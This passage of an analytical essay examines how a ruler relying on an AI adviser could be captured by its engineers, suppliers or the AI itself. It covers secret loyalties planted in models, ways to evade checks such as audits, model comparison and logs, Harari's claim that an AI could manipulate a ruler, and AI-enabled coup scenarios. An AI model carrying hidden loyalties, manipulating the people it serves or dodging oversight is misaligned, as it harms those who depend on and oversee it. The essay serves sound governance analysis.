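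In all these experiments the researchers knew the right answer, and in the reading tests a passage in the story could settle the argument. A ruler considering an invasion has no known answer or deciding passage to check the advice against. Two AIs could expose each other's errors about the number of enemy tanks, but no document records whether the enemy's army will fight. The two AIs would also normally share a document collection, along with any gaps in it.

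### Who runs the checks?

Each way of checking the adviser gives someone new influence over the ruler. If he scores its forecasts, someone has to record what happened, and a statistics office that also supplies the adviser's data can falsify the harvest figures to match a wrong forecast. If he orders spot checks, someone has to choose which answers to check and could leave out those about an invasion. If he has two AIs debate, someone has to supply both, write their instructions and deliver the transcript. If he buys another AI to inspect the first, he needs a reason to trust its makers too.

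The ruler can have the checkers checked, but then he has to check the people who do that. He can stop only when he reaches something that he can see for himself, or that many people outside his control can see. Proofs reach that point quickly, because mathematicians all over the world use the proof checker Lean and want to find any mistakes in it. He can check a forecast of bread prices by sending a cousin to a few bakeries, but he can check a forecast of how an invasion will go only after he has invaded.

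Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that checks which normally work independently would begin to fail together if an AI became vastly more capable than the people overseeing it. In an ordinary government, an auditor may catch a mistake that a rival minister misses. If neither understands the AI adviser's reasoning, both have to ask the engineers to explain it, so their checks are no longer independent. Rost's argument concerns a future superintelligence, and an auditor can still understand much of what today's advisers do. But a ruler who knows little about economics could already face this problem on economic policy.

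### Does power pass to the builders or to the AI itself?

If the ruler can't judge the advice, whoever can shape it gains power over him. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the company supplying the AI could have this power, even when everyone has equal access to the best AI, because it decides which positions its models will argue for. A ruler's supplier might train his adviser to find fault with every rival product. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, a forum post, raises the worry that developers have an incentive to train away an AI's concerns about AI development. An adviser without those concerns might never tell the ruler that he was relying on it too much.

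The ruler's dependence on the adviser would grow with use. If it is better than his economists, he has little reason to keep paying them, and after ten years he may have nobody who could manage without it or judge a replacement. The supplier could then raise its price or delay an update without changing the adviser's answers. The changes to Grok's instructions show that people inside a company can steer what an AI tells its users. No public case shows a supplier doing this to a government.

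The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks the danger lies in the AI itself. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Noema magazine, he argues that AI is an agent that makes decisions, not a tool like the printing press. He says that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, but subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them, and that a dictator who adopts AI is taking on a subordinate he has no chance of controlling. In another interview, Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he adds that an AI which manipulated an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the media, while in a dictatorship it would only have to manipulate "a single paranoid individual".

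Harari's history supports the claim that autocrats are easy to capture through the people around them. But Sejanus had ambitions of his own, and Harari doesn't show that an AI adviser would. The later persuasion experiments make his view more plausible by showing that AIs can change people's minds better than experts can. However, the researchers chose what each AI argued for, so the experiments don't show that an AI would manipulate a ruler for its own ends.

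Power could still pass to the AI without any plot. The ruler may sign its recommendations because they are usually better than his own ideas, and deferring can be rational on subjects he knows little about. If his ministers do the same and the engineers can't follow the adviser's reasoning, nobody is really making the decisions. In *AI #197* (December 2026), Zvi reports a growing recognition that strong forces would push people to hand control to a superintelligence once one existed. The prediction concerns systems more capable than today's, and commentators still disagree about it.

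For now, the argument that the builders control the adviser is stronger. An engineer can make it favour grain exports without understanding its reasoning, because he only has to test whether his changes produce the answer he wants. If AIs became so capable that even their makers could no longer steer them, Harari would be right about the autocrat, and his argument would apply to the builders too.

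One reply to both views is that a ruler can judge advice by its results without understanding it, as patients do with doctors. Rost discusses a version of this idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that people can have good reason to obey an authority if doing so helps them act on the reasons they already have. They can judge the authority by its record, but only while they can still assess that record independently.

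How much a ruler can learn from an adviser's record depends largely on its length. Suppose an honest adviser is right about 80% of decisions and a captured one about 60%, and the ruler trusts any adviser that is right on at least eight of ten decisions. The captured adviser passes this test 17% of the time, and the honest one fails it 32% of the time. With a hundred decisions and a pass mark of 70, the captured adviser passes less than 3% of the time and the honest one fails less than 1% of the time. A ruler can collect a hundred results on bread prices within a year. Few rulers start ten wars, and each war is different, so the record on wars will never be long enough.

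The ruler could use the adviser's record on bread prices to decide whether to trust it about a war. That is reasonable if the adviser is as skilled and honest about war as it is about bread prices. But an operator who wants the war can leave the bread forecasts alone for years and tamper only with the advice about the war. The accurate forecasts will then help to convince the ruler to trust that advice.

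## What can a ruler do to keep the operators honest, and at what price?

An adviser's record can't prove that its operators are honest, so the ruler has to deal with the operators themselves. He could hire engineers who have little to gain by betraying him, use rival advisers to check each other, buy a model that his own officials can't alter, or get rid of most of the staff.

### Loyal engineers

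In *Dictators and Their Viziers*, the economists Egorov and Sonin model a ruler choosing a vizier, or chief minister, whom plotters may later ask for help. A more competent vizier is a greater risk to the ruler because he can better judge whether a plot will succeed, and therefore when he would gain by betraying the ruler.

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of plots against the ruler would succeed. A vizier who joins a successful plot gains as much as he would lose by joining a failed one, so he joins only if he thinks success is more likely than not. A shrewd vizier, who judges nine plots in ten correctly, joins a plot that looks promising to him because it has a 79% chance of succeeding. A mediocre vizier, who judges six in ten correctly, stays loyal even when a plot looks promising to him, because its chance is only 39%.

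If fewer than 10% of plots would succeed, even the shrewd vizier never joins one, so a secure ruler can safely employ him. Between 10% and 40%, only the mediocre vizier never joins. Above 40%, both join plots that look promising, so the ruler gains no loyalty by choosing the mediocre one.

*Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), by one of the model's two authors, calls it a "toy model", which gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise forecasts. The model fits engineers less well than viziers, because it defines competence as political judgement. An engineer can be very good at fine-tuning without being able to predict which prince will win the succession. A ruler might therefore look for skilled engineers with poor political judgement.

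But engineers may learn politics on the job. An engineer who can read the ruler's questions knows which general the ruler distrusts and whether the ruler is worried about his own health. After a year, even an engineer with no interest in the court could judge how likely a plot was to succeed better than most ministers could.

An engineer also can't take power himself. Gehlbach describes a model he is developing with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in which a dictator's right-hand man can try to replace him in a palace or military coup. An engineer has to help someone else do that and hope for a reward. But his patron may decide it is safer to get rid of the one man who knows what they did to the adviser, and an engineer who expects this has a good reason to stay loyal.

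A skilled engineer may also have less to fear from the ruler's fall, because companies abroad would hire him. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016) models a subordinate whose choice of how loyal to be affects the ruler's chances of survival. A ruler could take away the engineers' passports, but then the best ones would be reluctant to take the job.

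A ruler with a mediocre technical team could still have a very capable adviser, because the supplier does the hardest work before the model arrives. But the team's own work would suffer. It might build a document collection that misses half the harvest returns, or fail to notice when an update changes the answers. The team would also depend more on the supplier, because nobody in the palace could tell whether the supplier's explanations made sense.

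If engineers are clumsy, a dishonest colleague can also delete a document and the deletion will look like one more accident. Severe punishment makes this worse, because an engineer who could be shot for an honest mistake will conceal it, and his concealment will look the same as capture.

### Two biased experts instead of one

A ruler who can't find honest operators may still get honest advice from biased ones. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) adds a second expert to Crawford and Sobel's model of biased advice. Both experts know the right answer, each knows about the other, and they speak in turn.

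In the grain example, the trade ministry's aide wanted exports 0.1 too high, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ruler could learn only whether exports should be low or high. Now suppose an aide from the famine relief office, who wants exports 0.1 too low, speaks first. The ruler follows the relief aide's figure unless the trade aide names one at least 0.2 higher, in which case the ruler follows the trade aide's figure.

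Suppose the right amount is 0.4, the relief aide wants 0.3, and the trade aide wants 0.5. If the relief aide truthfully reports 0.4, the trade aide can accept that or object and force the ruler up to 0.6. Both are 0.1 away from what he wants, so he gains nothing by objecting. If the relief aide claims 0.35 instead, the trade aide can object and get 0.55, which he much prefers to 0.35. The relief aide would then end up further from 0.3 than if he had been honest, so he tells the truth for fear that his rival will object.

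This works for every right amount below 0.8. Above that, the trade aide would have to threaten exports of more than 1, which is impossible, so the ruler learns only that the right amount is above 0.8. His average loss falls from about 0.031 with the trade aide alone to about 0.0007.

A second expert who leans the same way as the first is little or no help. In Krishna and Morgan's example, where the experts' biases are 1/40 and 1/9, the ruler loses 0.0083 on average if he asks only the less biased expert. If he relies on both, and each knows about the other, he loses at least 0.0247. If neither knew that he was asking the other, he could do only slightly better than with one expert, losing 0.0081. The Qing emperors' secret palace memorials allowed this kind of comparison.

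Two extremists are no use to the ruler either. In this model, an extremist has a bias of at least 0.5 and would always rather have the highest (or lowest) possible exports than the right amount. If only one expert is an extremist, the ruler should let him speak first, because if he speaks last, the two are no more useful than a single expert. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that two opposed experts may reveal everything if they can answer each other in a longer debate.

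*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) found that even strongly biased experts can reveal the whole truth when a decision involves more than one issue. Suppose the ruler must set grain exports and the price of bread. The trade aide wants exports far too high and the treasury aide wants bread far too expensive, but each agrees with the ruler on the other issue. The ruler can then ask the trade aide about bread and the treasury aide about exports.

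The method also works when an expert is biased on both issues. If the trade aide wants exports and port spending each 0.1 too high, he has no reason to lie about the difference between the two figures. The ruler can ask him for that difference, but must get the rest from an expert with a different mix of biases. If every expert wants more exports and port spending in the same proportion, the ruler can't learn anything more this way.

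Battaglini's 1999 draft includes an example from the 1977 American debate over the Clean Air Act. Supporters of tighter rules told Congress a great deal about health and the environment but almost nothing about jobs, while the car industry talked almost entirely about jobs. Congress still learned a lot, because each side supplied what the other left out.

A ruler could copy this by having the trade ministry and the relief office each run an AI adviser with its own staff and documents. He would pay for two systems, and twice as many people would know his secrets. He would also need to know the direction and size of each office's bias, which the models assume he does. The two offices could also collude secretly. The relief office might accept high grain exports this year if the trade ministry supports a larger relief budget next year, and both advisers would then recommend the same export figure.

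These models also assume that the experts know the truth. In 1958, a second ministry in Beijing would have received the same inflated harvest reports as the first.

### Comparing models from different makers

Opposed ministries don't help if both use a model with a secret loyalty that its maker installed. Banerjee's suggestion of having models from several companies check one another's work could expose it, because one person is unlikely to have access to every company. If one model favours the interior minister, the others' checks should show that its recommendations don't follow from the facts.

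Banerjee thinks this would fail if an attacker got into all the companies, or if one company moved so far ahead that no other model could check its work. He thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead, so he doesn't rely on this method alone.

The more immediate problem for an autocrat is that all the models may receive the same inputs, including any gaps in the document collection and anything the secretary adds to the question. Two local companies may also have built differently named products on the same underlying model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that shared models or training data make separate systems fail together.

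Asking the same model repeatedly adds very little information. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an experiment in which ten copies of a model forecast events in a simulated market. Together they had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. They were right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy alone, which was right 70.2% of the time.

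The number 1.4 comes from how strongly the copies' errors correlate. If n forecasters' errors have an average correlation of r, they count as about n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters. Ten forecasters therefore count as ten if their errors are uncorrelated and as one if they are perfectly correlated. The average correlation between copies in the experiment was 0.68. For copies of Mistral's model it was 0.83, so ten of them counted as about 1.2.

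Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known outcomes and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests this may be because the companies train on much of the same internet text, adjust their models using similar human ratings, and build them to similar designs.

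Those correlations probably overstate how much the models share faults. The study defined an error as the difference between the forecast and the outcome. If two excellent forecasters both give a strike a 70% chance and it happens, both are off by 30 points in the same direction, though neither made a mistake. Some of the questions and their answers may also have been in the models' training data. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim that models agree too much depends on how much agreement one should expect, and that difficult questions are the ones many models get wrong.

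A ruler would learn more from counting how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) does. His staff could try this with multiple-choice questions about past harvests. With four options, two wrong models would choose the same answer a third of the time if they guessed independently. If they match much more often than that, the ruler shouldn't treat their agreement about this year's harvest as two separate opinions.

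Similarity between models is less of a problem when the ruler is looking for a secret loyalty, and it can even help. Suppose that an engineer has tampered with 5% of one adviser's answers, and that each of those answers differs from a second model's. If the two models would otherwise disagree on 30% of questions, a disagreement has only a 15% chance of being due to tampering. If they would otherwise disagree on 10%, the chance rises to 34%. Similar models therefore make tampering easier to find, but their agreement that an invasion will succeed is very weak evidence that it will.

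Even at 34%, most disagreements don't come from tampering. *Monoculture Robust Learning* also cites research showing that equally accurate models can give conflicting answers about the same case. A ruler who compares models also has to show his question about the invasion to a second company.

### Who should supply the model?

A ruler's choice of supplier depends partly on whom he fears most. His interior minister may want to change what the adviser says about the police budget. A company on another continent probably doesn't care about that budget, but its government may care a great deal about the ruler's plans for an invasion.

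The ruler could have the state build a model, rent one from a foreign company, or download an open-weight model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can run it on their own computers.

| Source of the model | Who could tamper with the model itself | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Built by the state | Its own engineers and the officials who direct them | Domestic staff, or a foreign government that blocks the sale of computer chips |
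| Rented from abroad | The foreign company's staff, perhaps on their government's orders | The company or its government, within minutes |
| Open-weight, run at home | The original developer before publication, and domestic engineers afterwards | Nobody can take back the downloaded copy, but the developer can stop publishing new versions |

A state-built model gives domestic operators the most power, because they control everything from pretraining onwards. Few states could build one that matched the best commercial models. The officials in charge would also be reluctant to admit that it had fallen behind.

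If a ruler rents a model from a company, the ruler's own engineers can't change the model unless the company lets them fine-tune it, but they can still write the system prompt and choose the documents it uses. The company can replace the model overnight and may be able to read the ruler's questions. Running the model on secure government infrastructure, as the UAE plans to do with most of its AI agents, should make both harder.

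Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a future in which a few AI companies, mostly in the United States and China, could punish countries by denying them access to essential systems. He considers this extreme outcome unlikely and expects it only if AI becomes far more capable and the companies face little competition. If a ruler lost his AI adviser today, it would be a nuisance, or much worse if he hadn't kept his economists.

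An open-weight model protects best against being cut off, and it also lets the ruler check that nobody has altered his copy. A hash is a short code calculated from the model's files, and changing even one number in them would almost certainly produce a different code. The ruler could ask a nephew studying abroad to calculate the hash of a fresh download and read it to him over the telephone. If it matches the hash of the palace's copy, the two copies are the same.

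The check stops working once the palace engineers fine-tune the model, because fine-tuning legitimately changes the weights. The ruler could forbid fine-tuning and let them adapt the model only through the system prompt and the document collection, both of which he can read. But the answers might be clumsier, especially in a language with little text online. A matching code also can't show whether the original developer put in a secret loyalty before publishing the model. Thousands of people can examine a popular model, which helps, but few will test whether it favours a particular general in the ruler's country.

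### Replacing the staff with AI

A ruler who distrusts his staff might prefer to have almost none. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could make this possible. Even a dictator currently needs soldiers to enforce his orders, civil servants to carry them out and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. If AI systems could do all this work and were loyal only to him, he would no longer need anyone's cooperation. He could even replace the allies who had helped him take power.

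In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains how needing other people's cooperation restrains a leader. The leader can't be too open about grabbing power, because he has to give his supporters reasons they can accept, and officials with ethical standards may refuse to help with the worst kinds of surveillance. After a military coup in Ghana, Davidson says, people were so dissatisfied that the officers handed power back to a more democratic government. He suggests that with powerful enough AI, the officers might have replaced everyone who wouldn't cooperate.

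The argument concerns systems that outperform the best human experts and robots that can fully replace soldiers, which Davidson and colleagues say would need capabilities far beyond those of 2025. The jobs closest to an AI adviser are easier to automate. A ruler could replace the secretary with software that types his spoken questions. He could also replace the aide by having the model write its own one-page summary, though the summary could still leave out a warning.

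Having fewer operators reduces the chance of hiring a disloyal one, but it also leaves fewer people to notice him. Suppose each operator has a 5% chance of being disloyal, and each honest colleague of a disloyal operator has a 25% chance of noticing and telling the ruler. With seven operators, there is a 30% chance that at least one is disloyal, but if only one is, his six colleagues have an 82% chance of exposing him. With two operators, the chance that at least one is disloyal falls to 10%, but if only one is, his colleague has a 25% chance of exposing him. Overall, the ruler has an unexposed disloyal operator about 6% of the time with a staff of seven and 7% with a staff of two.

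With other figures, the smaller staff might do slightly better. But each of the two remaining operators would hold several posts, so a disloyal one could do much more damage. He could choose the documents, write the system prompt and show the model to the auditors himself. Past rulers often learned of a betrayal from somebody nearby, as the Zhengde emperor did when one eunuch accused another. If software has replaced the clerks, it may not report the engineer who controls it.

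Davidson and colleagues think leaders of AI projects are most likely to install secret loyalties, especially if they have replaced their own employees with AI systems loyal only to them. A chief executive could tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and no human employee would know. A trusted engineer could do the same to a ruler who let him run everything alone with AI assistants. Replacing staff would make the ruler less dependent on secretaries and clerks, but it would give more power to the few people who could still change the system.

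A disloyal engineer could seize power by controlling only some of a country's military AIs. Davidson says that if 10% were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a confused crisis, the plotter could win. He and his co-authors recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. An autocrat would probably accept that limit for everyone but himself.

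### Auditors, and records the ruler may not want

An outside auditor could look for tampering that colleagues miss. But Carvalho asks who controls the people who control the AI, and a ruler would have to ask the same about his auditors. They could be bribed, just as a governor bribed the data official who was supposed to check someone else's work.

An auditor in an autocracy also has reason to fear reporting what he finds. If he reports that the adviser favours the crown prince, he makes an enemy of the next ruler, and if he keeps quiet, the current ruler has no easy way of knowing that he found anything. A foreign auditor has less to fear because he can go home afterwards, but he takes with him detailed knowledge of how the ruler makes decisions.

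The ruler could test an auditor by having someone plant a few faults and seeing whether the auditor reports them. This should catch a lazy auditor. It works less well against one whom the interior minister has bribed, because the minister can tell him exactly which fault to ignore. The auditor can then report all the others and look thorough. Two auditors from rival ministries would be harder to bribe, though they might use their reports to attack each other's ministries.

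Logs would make any auditor's work easier. They are harder to rewrite secretly if each new entry includes a hash calculated from the entry before it, because someone who changed an entry from March would have to recalculate every hash since. If the ruler writes down the latest hash each Friday and keeps the note himself, he can later check whether anybody has altered an older entry. He still can't detect an entry that was false when an operator made it, or a question that the system never recorded.

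The ruler may not want such a reliable record. If the adviser warned him about hunger in May and he kept exporting grain, the log would prove that he knew. A successor could publish it, and a rival general could use it to justify a coup. Without the log, he could blame the trade minister, as rulers have often blamed their ministers. His recorded questions could also hurt him by revealing which province he expected to rebel or how ill he felt.

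The ruler could encrypt the log and hold the only key, but then auditors could work only when he let them. He could also delete old entries, but doing so after a month would destroy the evidence before the harvest figures turned out to be wrong. To catch a dishonest aide, he has to keep the AI's full answer and the aide's summary at least until the consequences appear, which for a war could take years.

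### What each remedy can reach

The remedies protect different parts of the chain between the ruler's office and his desk.

| Remedy | Data | Wording of questions and instructions | Training | Summaries | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less ambitious engineers | Little effect on provincial officials | Fewer deliberate changes | Fewer deliberate changes | Little effect on aides | More accidental faults |
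| Advisers run by opposed ministries | Helps if each collects its own | Helps if each writes its own | Helps if they use different models | Helps if each summarises separately | Two staffs, and possible secret bargains |
| Models from different makers | No help with shared documents | No help with shared questions | Can expose one maker's secret loyalty | No help if one aide reads all the answers | Another company learns his secrets |
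| Unaltered open-weight model | No help | No help | Stops later changes, but not the developer's own | No help | Possibly clumsier answers |
| AI in place of staff | No help with padded returns | Removes the secretary | Gives the remaining engineers more power | Removes the aide | Fewer people to warn him |
| Auditors and logs | Can show which documents the model read | Can show who changed them | Can find some secret loyalties | Can show what an aide cut | A record that others could use against him |

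The wording of the questions and the summaries of the answers are the easiest to protect. A ruler can type his own questions, read the system prompt once a month and read the full answers on important subjects. This takes several hours a week but no new technology. To protect the model's training, he needs either skilled people he can trust or a model that his own people can't change.

The AI adviser's data are the hardest part to protect, because most of the people who could falsify them work far from the palace and have never worked with the adviser. A rival ministry with its own surveyors could expose some false reports, but none of the other remedies gives a frightened county official a reason to report a failed harvest.
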